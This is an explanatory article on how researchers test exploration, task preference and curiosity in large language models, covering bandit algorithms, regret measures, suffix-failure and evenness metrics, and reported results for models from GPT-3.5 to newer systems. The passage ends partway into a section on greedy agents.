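# Exploration and task preferences in large language models

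## What exploration, preference and curiosity mean in these tests

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one short fragment (a token) at a time, and with additional software it can also run code, search the web or play a game. Researchers have begun to test how these models behave when they have some freedom to choose what they do. Some tests measure whether a model seeks out information it lacks. Others record which tasks it picks from a pair or a list, or which tasks and conversations it leaves when it has the option.

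The terms used in these tests predate language models. "Exploration" and "regret" come from statistics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. "Revealed preference" comes from economics and "curiosity" from psychology, though computer scientists have had their own version of it since the early 1990s. In tests of language models, these words describe behaviour. A model that picks poetry over accounting nine times in ten has a preference in this sense, whether or not it experiences anything.

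### How a language model learns

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue nearly any kind of text, such as a textbook chapter on gambling strategy or a diary entry by someone bored at work.

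Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will favour, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's weights to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Developers also use rewards that need no human judge, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Both pretraining and post-training matter when interpreting a preference test, because a model may write "I'd love to look into that" either because people write such things or because raters liked it, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone.

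Most of the tests rely on in-context learning, which Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, describe as solving a problem from a description and data in the prompt (the text the model receives), without updating the model's parameters. In a game of a hundred rounds, the tester's software typically calls the model a hundred times, each time sending the rules and a record of the earlier rounds. Anything the model learns about the game has to come from that record.

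### The multi-armed bandit

Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to choose an action for the information it may give. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best given the evidence so far. The standard problem for studying both is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently.

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic bandit problem. A player has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the player picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the player does not know at the start. In the simplest case, each reward is either 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss). The original application was medical trials, where a doctor who gives each patient the treatment that has done best so far may never find out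 that another one is better.

Total winnings are a poor yardstick, since some sets of machines pay more than others. Researchers therefore measure regret, the reward that a player loses by not always choosing the best arm:

R_T = T·μ* − E[Σ μ_(a_t)]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, a_t is the arm chosen in round t, μ_(a_t) is that arm's average reward, and the sum runs over all T rounds. E is the expected value over the randomness in the game. Suppose there are five arms, one that wins 60% of the time and four that win 40% of the time. Over 100 rounds, always choosing the best arm yields 60 wins on average. Choosing at random yields 44, a regret of 16, and sticking to one of the worse arms yields 40, a regret of 20. The formula uses the arms' true averages instead of the actual payouts because chance alone can move the result of a single 100-round run by about five wins in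 either direction.

Some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) recall in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. A good strategy keeps regret close to that slow growth, rather than letting it rise at a constant rate as a bad strategy does.

#### Greedy choice

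The greedy rule tries each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest average so far. This rule often fails. With the five arms above, the best arm loses on its first play with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four wins on its first play with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Both happen in roughly 35 runs out of 100, and the greedy rule then never plays the best arm again, because that arm's average stays at zero while some other arm's average stays above zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a run a suffix failure if the player never chooses the best arm again after some round. Sampling each arm more times at the start makes suffix failures less likely but does not rule them out.

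A common fix, ε-greedy, picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise plays greedily. If ε is constant, the player keeps picking worse arms at random, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Auer and colleagues let ε shrink over time. In their simulations, this rule nearly always did best when it was well tuned, but its performance deteriorated quickly when it wasn't.

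#### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound (UCB) approach adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus is larger for arms that the player has tried less. In UCB1, the version by Auer and colleagues for rewards between 0 and 1, the score is

index = average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far, n is the number of plays of that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The player chooses the arm with the highest index. Suppose that after 100 plays of a two-armed bandit the record looks like this:

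| Arm | Plays | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| B | 10 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

UCB1 plays B, although B has done worse. The index is an optimistic estimate, roughly the best average reward that the arm might still turn out to have. It is not a forecast, since no arm can give a reward of 1.26 when the maximum is 1. Slivkins points out that an arm can have a high index because its rewards have been high or because the player knows little about it, and that either is a good reason to play it.

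If B's average stayed at 0.30, UCB1 would play it another 33 times before going back to A. The amount of exploration depends on the exact formula. Slivkins's version uses the logarithm of the total number of rounds in place of ln t. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who compare language models with UCB, use a bonus of only √(1/n) because it tends to work better in practice. With that bonus, the scores are 0.56 for A and 0.62 for B, and the player returns to A after six more plays of B. So when a chart compares a model with "UCB", readers need the formula to know how much exploration to expect.

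#### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, introduced in a 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's true average reward, based on the results so far. In each round it draws one value at random from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has rarely been tried has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is played. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the best arm has the highest draw in nearly every round.

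Given a win-or-lose record close to the one in the table (40 or 41 wins in 90 plays for A, 3 in 10 for B), Thompson sampling with a flat starting distribution would play B next with a probability of about one in five. From the same record, the greedy rule would play A and UCB1 would play B. A single choice of A is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of player made it.

### Directed and random exploration

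Directed exploration favours options because little is known about them, and UCB is the clearest example. Random exploration is variation in choice that does not depend on what is unknown, as when an ε-greedy player picks an arm at random. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with restaurants. Someone who skips a favourite place to try one that has just opened, and keeps going back until its quality is clear, is using directed exploration. Picking places at random in a new neighbourhood is an example of random exploration.

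Tomov and colleagues count Thompson sampling as random exploration, as psychologists often do, but its randomness grows with the total uncertainty about all the options, so it also depends on what is unknown. To try to distinguish it from UCB in people's choices, they had 31 volunteers choose between options labelled either "safe" (the same reward every time) or "risky" (a varying reward). When one option was safe and the other risky, people leaned towards the risky one even at equal expected value, as UCB predicts. When both were risky, their choices followed the difference in value less closely than when both were safe, as Thompson sampling predicts, although this effect was weak in this small sample.

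People also explore more when they have more time to use what they learn. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), participants had either one or six choices in each game. Information has no further value to a player with only one choice left. When participants had six choices, they sought information more and their choices were noisier.

Unlike people, language models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it takes the most probable token every time. At higher values, it draws at random, with more weight on probable tokens. An odd choice may then come from the random draw alone, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran models at temperature zero to isolate any exploration that comes from the model itself.

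### Stated and revealed preference

Unlike a bandit task, which has a right answer in the long run, a choice between writing a sonnet and fixing a spreadsheet has none, so tests of task preference borrow their logic from economics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what people prefer from what they buy, without relying on reports of their inner satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first.

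A language model's stated preference is what it says it would choose when nothing follows from the answer. Its revealed preference is what it chooses when it must then do what it chose. The two can differ in people, who may say they prefer documentaries but watch something else. There is more reason to expect a difference in a language model, because post-training partly shapes how it talks about itself. The analogy with shopping is imperfect, because a shopper gives up money, while it is much less clear what a model gives up when it takes on the longer of two tasks.

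### Curiosity in psychology and in machine learning

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne defined curiosity in 1966 as a "condition of discomfort, due to inadequacy of information, that motivates specific exploration" (quoted in *Piquing Curiosity*). Under this definition, only the search for a particular missing piece of information counts as curiosity. *Curiosidad y Exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish translation of the same article, distinguishes this from diversive exploration, in which an animal or a person looks for any kind of stimulation, from any source.

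One of Berlyne's experiments illustrates the difference. People looked at a blurred picture and could press a key to replace it. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture was a better reward than an even sharper picture of something else. The reward seemed to work best when the first picture was moderately blurred, so that people could make out something but not recognise it. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, report a similar pattern with trivia questions. People were most curious when they had some idea of the answer but lacked confidence, and would pay for an answer they could have had free after the session.

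Many psychologists add that the motive for curiosity must be internal. Kidd and Hayden explain that, on this view, paying a small amount to learn how a gamble will turn out before betting on it is information-seeking but not curiosity, because the information helps the person profit. An ordinary bandit task would then not test curiosity, since every sample may raise later winnings. Kidd and Hayden prefer a looser definition, a drive state for information, partly because an observer often cannot tell internal from external motives. A monkey that works for a look out of a window, for example, may expect the view to be useful. Their caution is reasonable for animals, but someone testing a language model writes the rules and can at least build a task in which the information earns nothing.

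Computer scientists needed a definition of curiosity that they could program. In the version that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1991, an agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. This leads the agent to seek out observations that it predicts badly, and those observations improve its predictions. The method works as long as the agent can learn to predict what surprises it.

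Curiosity based on prediction error fails in front of a television that shows static. The static stays unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for surprise has no reason to leave. This is the "noisy TV" problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) identifies four causes of prediction error. Error that comes from having seen few similar examples is the kind worth pursuing. The other causes are random outcomes (such as coin flips), a predictor that lacks information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good predictor. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a virtual maze, with an action that changed the channel. The randomness was a problem for curiosity-driven agents, although the games in the same study had shown no such effect.

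*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which the size of the trap can be calculated. The left half is predictable, but in the right half each visit to a cell produces a new random pattern of 200 zeros and ones. The best possible prediction there is one half for every digit, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, about 7.07, however long training lasts. The error on the left can fall towards zero, so an agent rewarded for its own prediction error will come to earn more on the right than on the left, even though it learns nothing there.

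According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time. Researchers now call this learning progress, and in its simplest form the reward is the prediction error before an observation minus the error after learning from it. Static gives no reward because the error does not fall, and a blank wall gives none because there was no error to begin with. A puzzle that the agent is starting to understand gives a high reward. Another remedy had the agent predict only those features of the world that it could affect, but this failed once the agent had a remote control for the television.

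Learning progress has since returned to psychology as an account of human curiosity. It is harder to apply to language models, because their weights do not change during a test and any progress has to happen in the context. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that meet four requirements, or five in open-ended settings, and argue that current language-model agents merely "explore stochastically".

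### Skill, drive and liking

A model that settles on one arm after five rounds and never tries the others again may lack skill or drive. It may be unable to work out averages from a long record, or it may have the averages right but no tendency to explore further. Its choices would look the same in either case. A tester can begin to separate the two explanations by putting the averages in the prompt, which should help a model that cannot calculate them but make little difference to one with no tendency to explore. Exploring well is not proof of drive either, since UCB1 does it very well with a formula built from an average and a square root. It would be better evidence of drive if a model looked for information that could not increase its reward, for instance in the last round of a game, provided that the choice was not just noise.

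A different mistake is to read a preference for certain tasks as curiosity. A model that always chooses astronomy over tax law has shown a preference for astronomy, but it may be content to explain the phases of the moon repeatedly. Curiosity would show in a choice between an astronomy question that the model can already answer and one that it cannot. *Boredom and curiosity* makes a related distinction in people between boredom, which pushes them away from monotony towards any richer source, and curiosity, which pulls them towards a particular gap in what they know. A model that leaves a dull task for a livelier one is more like a bored person than a curious one, unless it also goes back for the answer it was missing.

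## How to run and read a bandit test

The standard procedure for giving a language model a bandit problem comes from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who ran it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in early 2024. Newer models have long since replaced those three, so the scores are out of date, but later testers have reused the prompts and the measures of failure.

### Setting up the game

The tester first chooses the number of arms and how often each one wins. The main game had five buttons, one that won 60% of the time and four that won 40%. An easier game had four, one that won 75% of the time and three that won 25%. GPT-4 had no suffix failures on the easier game with any of the button prompts the testers tried. But the greedy rule also does well there, with a higher median reward than UCB. Since a player can do well on this game without exploring, GPT-4's results on it are not evidence that it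 explores.

Next comes the prompt. It describes the buttons, gives the number of rounds, asks the model to maximise its total reward and fixes the format of the answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five things:

- the setting (pressing buttons, or choosing advertisements to show to website visitors)
- the framing (neutral, or with a hint about exploring)
- the history (a list of every round, or a summary with the number of plays and the average for each arm)
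- the answer (one arm, or a probability for each arm, from which the software then draws)
- the reasoning (an immediate answer, or step-by-step reasoning first)

Five features of the prompt have two options each, which makes 32 prompts. The testers ran the 16 that ask for a single arm at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. They ran the 16 that ask for probabilities only at temperature 0, since drawing an arm from those probabilities already adds randomness. This gives 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it, so for that model they also wrote versions that repeated the request at the end of every message.

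Most games lasted 100 rounds, and the testers played each combination 10 or 20 times with fresh random rewards. Each round took one call, so ten 100-round games took a thousand calls. The whole study used about 200,000 calls to GPT-3.5 and 50,000 to GPT-4. GPT-4 was slower and much more expensive, so the testers ran it on the main game with only ten combinations, ten times each. The algorithms used for comparison took almost no compute to simulate, and each played 1,000 games.

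### Why the score is not enough

The number of rounds a model wins is a weak measure of how well it explores. In the simulations, UCB won a median of about 51 rounds out of 100 and the greedy rule about 48. Luck shifts the total in a single game by about five wins, the average over ten games by about 1.5, and the difference between two such averages by more than 2, so a gap of three wins is hard to distinguish from luck. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt won a median of about 53, more than UCB, even though in half of its games it never chose the best arm after the midpoint. In the other games it had settled on the best arm early, and over 100 rounds those lucky games hid the bad ones.

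Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for signs of failure that appear even in short games. Their main measure is the suffix failure rate, which they measured as the share of games in which the model never chooses the best arm in the second half. A player that has stopped choosing the best arm learns nothing more about it, so a longer game is unlikely to help. The tester knows which arm is best and can therefore count these failures exactly.

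This measure doesn't detect a player that picks arms at random. With five arms, such a player would miss the best one for 50 rounds in a row only about once in 70,000 games, so it would almost always pass. The second measure, which does detect random play, is the share of rounds that went to the least-played arm, multiplied by the number of arms. It equals 1 if the player used all arms equally and is close to 0 if it abandoned at least one. For example, if the least-played of five arms was played eight times in 100 rounds, the value is 0.4. A good player's value falls as the game goes on. If the value stays high, the model is failing to use what it has learned, which the researchers call a uniform-like failure.

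### How greedy choice locks in

A suffix failure rate needs a yardstick, and the natural one is the greedy rule, which can lose the best arm on the opening plays. If the best of K arms wins with probability p and each of the others with probability q, this happens with probability

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − q)^(K−1))

For the five buttons this gives the same 35% as before, and for the easier four-armed game about 14%.

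The simulated failure rates were higher, at 48% and 19%, because the formula covers only the games lost on the opening plays. A game can also be lost later, for example if the best arm wins its first play and loses the next two. Its observed win rate is then one in three, and an arm that truly wins 40% of the time can easily stay above that for the rest of the game. So on the five-armed game, a model that fails in about half its games does no better on this measure than a player that never explores.

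### What GPT-4 did

The table gives some results for the five-armed game with 100 rounds. "Evenness" is the least-played-arm measure, and "greedy choices" are choices of an arm with the highest average so far. The basic prompt has the buttons, no hint, the full list of rounds and an immediate answer. All GPT-4 rows are at temperature 0.

| Player | Games | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy choices | Median wins |
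|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 51 |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 49 |
| Greedy rule | 1,000 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 48 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 53 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 10 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 52 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answer as probabilities | 10 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 47 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 10 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 54 |
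| GPT-4, the same with the request to reason repeated | 10 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 49 |

Only the prompt in the last row avoided both kinds of failure. It gave a slight hint, describing the model as "a bandit algorithm" in the button version. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed with every prompt, often in more than half of their games.

In a longer test, with 500 rounds and 20 games, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of games, and this time its winnings also fell well behind those of UCB and Thompson sampling. This supports using suffix failures as an early warning. The column of greedy choices shows that, with the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the leading arm only about half the time, less often than UCB did. But it tended to stay with one arm for many rounds whether or not that arm was ahead, so a low share of greedy choices does not mean that a model is exploring.

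Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested the successful prompt in 40 games of 200 rounds each, and 3% of the games had suffix failures. When they replaced the summary with the full list of rounds, the rate was 12%, and they concluded that the summary was essential. Those rates amount to one failed game with the summary and five without it. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The conclusion may well be right, but this comparison alone is weak evidence for it.

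They also tried a shorter test, in which the model sees a ready-made history of 30 rounds and makes a single choice. It didn't work well because there was no stable standard to compare the model with. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time when the history came from random play, but 9% of the time when the history came from UCB. Testing whether a model explores enough therefore requires letting it play whole games.

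### Fitting a model to the choices

Failure rates show whether a player stopped exploring too soon or never stopped, but not whether its exploration was directed or random. Psychologists separate the two by fitting a formula to the player's choices, and the same method works on language models. The psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz appear to have made the first such finding in a 2023 study that gave GPT-3 the game in which people have either one or six free choices. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as showing that GPT-3 could earn well but did little directed exploration.

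Zhang and colleagues compared newer models with people. In the fullest version of their formula, the probability of choosing arm k is proportional to

exp(β × [Q_k + φ·S_k + ρ·repeat_k])

Q_k is the player's estimate of the arm's average reward, S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, and repeat_k is 1 if the player chose this arm in the last round and 0 otherwise. A statistical program finds the β, φ and ρ that best match the player's choices. A high β means little random variation in those choices, a positive φ means directed exploration, and a positive ρ means that the player tends to repeat its last choice.

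Suppose arm A has an estimate of 5 with uncertainty 1, and arm B has an estimate of 3 with uncertainty 3. With β = 1 and no tendency to repeat, a player with φ = 0 chooses A 88% of the time. At φ = 1, B's larger uncertainty bonus exactly offsets its lower estimate, so the player chooses each arm half the time. At φ = −0.5, the player avoids uncertainty and chooses A 95% of the time.

The researchers used two games with published human data from earlier studies. In the first, 45 people played two arms with fixed average rewards for ten rounds at a time. In the second, 31 people played four arms for 300 rounds while the average rewards drifted, so a poor arm could become the best. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each with and without a request to think aloud. They also tested several "thinking" models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before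 they answer. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could adjust the amount of thinking without changing the prompt.

In the two-armed game, models that answered immediately chose more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration. Thinking generally raised φ and made the choices less random. The overall result was roughly human level, but individual models varied. GPT-4o-mini stayed below the human value even when it thought aloud, Gemini came close to it, and DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini (on its high setting) exceeded it.

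Earnings hardly differed in this game because the two arms' average rewards usually lay far apart compared with the noise in a single reward. Playing each arm once would put them in the right order about nine times in ten. The fitted values are more interesting than the earnings.

In the game with drifting averages, thinking still raised φ, except for GPT-4o-mini, but φ remained below zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. These two models still avoided the arms they knew least about, even though those arms may have improved since they were last chosen. The thinking models did not manage effective directed exploration either, but they earned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 beat the standard algorithms, which assume fixed averages, though people had the lowest regret.

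These numbers describe a player's choices and may not show how it made them. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, all three appeared to have a tendency to repeat their choices, although none has one built in. They repeat a choice because the same arm keeps ranking highest. The conclusion can also depend on the formula. Under the first one, o3-mini on its high setting shows more directed exploration than people do, but another, which measures how fast exploration declines, places o3-mini among players that explore too little. Both could be true of a player that checks uncertain arms early and then stops too soon.

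Other evidence suggests that thinking helps models use information more than it helps them collect it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, built a game that scores the two separately. One of four buttons is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the biased one. The tests earn nothing. People named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 68% for a perfect player, and the best language models did about as well as people. Longer reasoning reduced the losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points on average, but it reduced the losses from choosing poor tests by only 3.0 points. Every model chose its tests less well than people did, although for one model the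 difference could have been due to chance. The best test is always the available button most likely to be biased, so a model would also lose points by spreading its tests evenly.

The reasoning text is also not a good substitute for counting choices. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces on biochemistry design tasks. How strongly a trace leaned towards exploring did not correlate with how rare or novel the next choice was, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground that choice covered.

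### Two extremes in a delegation game

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit whose arms are other AI agents. A model has to pass simple sums, such as 10 + 32, to one of two peers instead of answering them itself. In the main version, one peer is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games of 50 rounds.

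The researchers plotted how often each model chose the better peer in each of the 30 games. The games clustered near 0 and near 50, a split that an average would have hidden. UCB's games formed a single hump towards the high end. The models had usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many games it was the worse one.

Picking the worse peer is only weak evidence of poor exploration, because the gap is small and the game is short. Even after 25 tries each, the weaker peer would be level or ahead in more than a quarter of games, and always choosing it loses only about five correct answers. The stronger evidence is that the models stopped checking the other peer. Their choices split into the same two extremes when both peers were right half the time, which suggests that early luck or some initial leaning determined which peer they favored. Qwen2.5-7B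 often gave nearly every question to a peer that was right 10% of the time while the other was right 50% of the time, and a shortage of data can't explain that. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more than the other two but still ended many games at one extreme.

This result is more surprising because the prompt already included a summary of each peer's record, an instruction to reason carefully and a warning that a peer with few attempts "may be underexplored". A similar prompt had worked for GPT-4 in the five-button game. Choi and colleagues changed the number of arms, the gap, the length of the game and the story, so it isn't clear which change explains the different result. A prompt that gets a model to explore in one bandit test may not do so in another.

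### Newer models

These bandit studies cover models up to GPT-5, but not the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from a related problem in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which simulates a laboratory that has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. Measurements are typically off by about 7%, so a high reading may be luck. The model uses each measurement to try a new candidate or repeat an old one, and names a single winner at the end. Unlike in a bandit, only the true value of that winner counts.

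Karim and Keon tested Opus 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and compared them with simple scripted strategies. On an artificial set of candidates, repeats made up 24% and 38% of the measurements by two scripts with no inside information. The figure was 75% for Opus 4.7 and more than 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, so these three models tried few candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated only 14% of the time and often named a winner it had measured once. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was closest to the scripts. All five models chose a worse winner than the simplest script did, but Karim and Keon had tuned that script after the runs, and the models had no similar advantage. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the simplest script, though the difference could be chance.

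So newer models still misjudge the balance, sometimes exploring too much and sometimes too little. A repeated measurement is also harder to interpret here than a repeated button press. The software rejected most of the models' new candidates as invalid, so a model that repeats an old candidate may have run out of valid new ones.

### Mistakes that change the result

The most common mistake is to play too few games. Suppose a prompt leads to a suffix failure in 10% of games. About a third of the time, a tester who plays ten games will see no failures and report a rate of zero. With 40 games, that happens less than 2% of the time. Five failures in ten games could also fit a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Adding rounds to each game doesn't make up for playing too few games, because a model that locks in early makes one real decision per game and then repeats it. The tester should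 also plot the games one by one, as Choi and colleagues did, because a model that splits its choices evenly in every game has the same average as one that locks onto each arm in half of its games.

Testing a single wording is just as risky. Two GPT-4 prompts in the table above differ only in whether they repeat the request to reason, but the share of greedy choices is 93% for one and 69% for the other. The names of the arms also matter. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) started from the successful 2024 prompt and gave models three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once reveals the best one. They scored regret from 0 (always the best arm) to 1 (always the worst).

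With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B's regret was about 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. Another version, about recommending clothes, used the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" for the arms. Swapping the top and bottom names, so that they no longer matched the rewards, raised Qwen3-32B's regret from 0.01 to 0.90 and OLMo-3.1-32B's from 0.00 to 1.00, which means that OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst arm in every round. Most of the misleading names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but its regret rose from 0.07 to 0.56 when the names drew on knowledge about clothes and climate.

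The size of the numbers can have a similar effect. Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which gave −25, −50 and −75. This is the same problem for a bandit algorithm that looks only at differences between arms, but the language models explored much more when the rewards were negative. With only ten games per condition, the exact figures are rough, but a swing from 0 to 1 is convincing even with so few games. A tester should at least use meaningless names, shuffle them between games and repeat the test with a different story and a different reward scale.

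Finally, a tester can mistake random sampling for exploration. GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in 50% of its games at temperature 0 and in none at temperature 1. But the higher temperature had made its choices more random, and the model did not use the information from the extra plays. Its evenness rose from 0.16 to 0.41, while its median winnings stayed at about 44 in 100, which is what choosing at random would earn.

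Running the same prompt at several temperatures is a simple way to check whether temperature affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their non-thinking models, the fitted values shifted only slightly and in no consistent direction, so temperature is unlikely to explain their results. The timing of unusual choices, and which arms are chosen, also help distinguish useful exploration from random noise. In a game with fixed averages, useful exploration favours arms with few plays and fades as evidence builds up, while random choices can land on any arm and are as common in round 90 as in round 10.

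## Finding out why a model under-explores, and what helps

A model may settle on one arm too early for several reasons. It may misread the record of earlier rounds, or copy whatever choice appears there most often. It may work out which arm to try and then pick another. It may rely on the arms' names more than on their rewards, or its training may have favoured immediate rewards. A suffix failure rate doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, so researchers have built tests that isolate them one at a time.

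### Can the model use the record?

The simplest check removes the need to explore. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a finished record of a five-armed bandit and asked which arm had the highest average reward so far. They graded each answer against the averages in the record, not the arms' true averages, so models weren't penalized when random rewards made a worse arm look best.

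GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. This partly explains why they had failed whole bandit games when the prompt listed every round, because a model can't exploit what it has learned if it can't find the leading arm in the list. If GPT-5-mini stopped exploring too early in a game of this size, the cause would have to be something other than failing to find the leading arm.

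Models do less well in contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on information (the context) that the player sees before each choice, such as a description of the person who wants a film recommendation. A table of each arm's average reward is then not enough to identify the best one. Harris and Slivkins used numbers on a screen as the context, and the model had to infer from past rounds how they affected each button's reward. GPT-4 was nearly perfect with one number, two buttons and 50 rounds of data, but it got worse as the problem grew.

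Linear regression, a standard method that fits straight lines to data, beat every language model on the larger problems, even in a text-based version whose rewards did not follow straight lines. In that version, regression picked the right action about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did worse. A tester should therefore run this check on a problem as large as the one in the main test, because a perfect score on five buttons is weak evidence of how a model will do on harder cases.

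### Proposing options

Harris and Slivkins also tested the opposite skill, finding options worth trying when there are too many to try them all. In one task, a model proposed ten of 1,682 films, and UCB1 then played 1,000 rounds with only those ten, earning rewards based on one user's ratings. They repeated this for 943 users. Out of a possible 1,000, lists from Mistral-7B, a small open model, earned about 735 on average and lists from Qwen-2.5 earned 672, compared with 570 for random lists.

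Models also did well at suggesting titles for research papers from their abstracts. Across six fields of physics, GPT-4o's five suggestions scored between 0.68 and 0.83 for similarity to the real title, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for a search method. The comparison somewhat favors the model because the search method could only return the titles of other papers.

The model lists films that are probably good, given what people have written about them, and UCB1 is then used to find the best ones. This is a useful skill, but it is not directed exploration. The method also depends on the names giving accurate information about the rewards.

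### When names mislead

The three-armed game by Austin and colleagues shows what happens when names are misleading. In its farming version, the model chooses one of three fields, whose names give a rank ("Highest"), draw on general knowledge ("Productive Grassland", "Arid Desert") or have a pleasant or unpleasant tone ("Phenomenal", "Repulsive"). The table gives regret, again from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), first with helpful names that matched the yields and then with misleading ones.

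| Type of name | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Tone | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Since the yields did not vary, UCB1's regret of 0.15 presumably comes from trying each field once. A model can score much lower only by skipping some fields and happening to be right. OLMo did this with the helpful general-knowledge names and scored 0.01, but the same shortcut gave it a regret of 0.97 when the names were wrong. Low regret in a task with helpful names is therefore poor evidence that a model explores.

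Trouble keeping track of rewards cannot explain these failures, because the prompt already gave the average reward of each arm. The names are only part of OLMo's problem. Even with random strings as names, it scored 0.47 when the prompt described a farm, compared with 0.29 when the prompt called the task a bandit.

The researchers also tested what makes a model leave its first choice. They forced the first choice to be the arm with the best-sounding name and set its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero, while the size of the reward had no clear effect. A reward of −0.1 gives no more information about the untried arms than a reward of 0.1 does, so these models seem to have reacted to the minus sign as a mark of failure rather than to how little they knew about the other arms.

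A warning that the names might be misleading usually led the models to try slightly more arms. Adding "Make sure to explore" had a much larger effect. Together these changes usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. An instruction to explore takes the decision away from the model, so a better score doesn't show that the model can judge when exploring is worthwhile.

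### Greediness, copying and ignored calculations

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for three failures in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion weights (2B, 9B and 27B).

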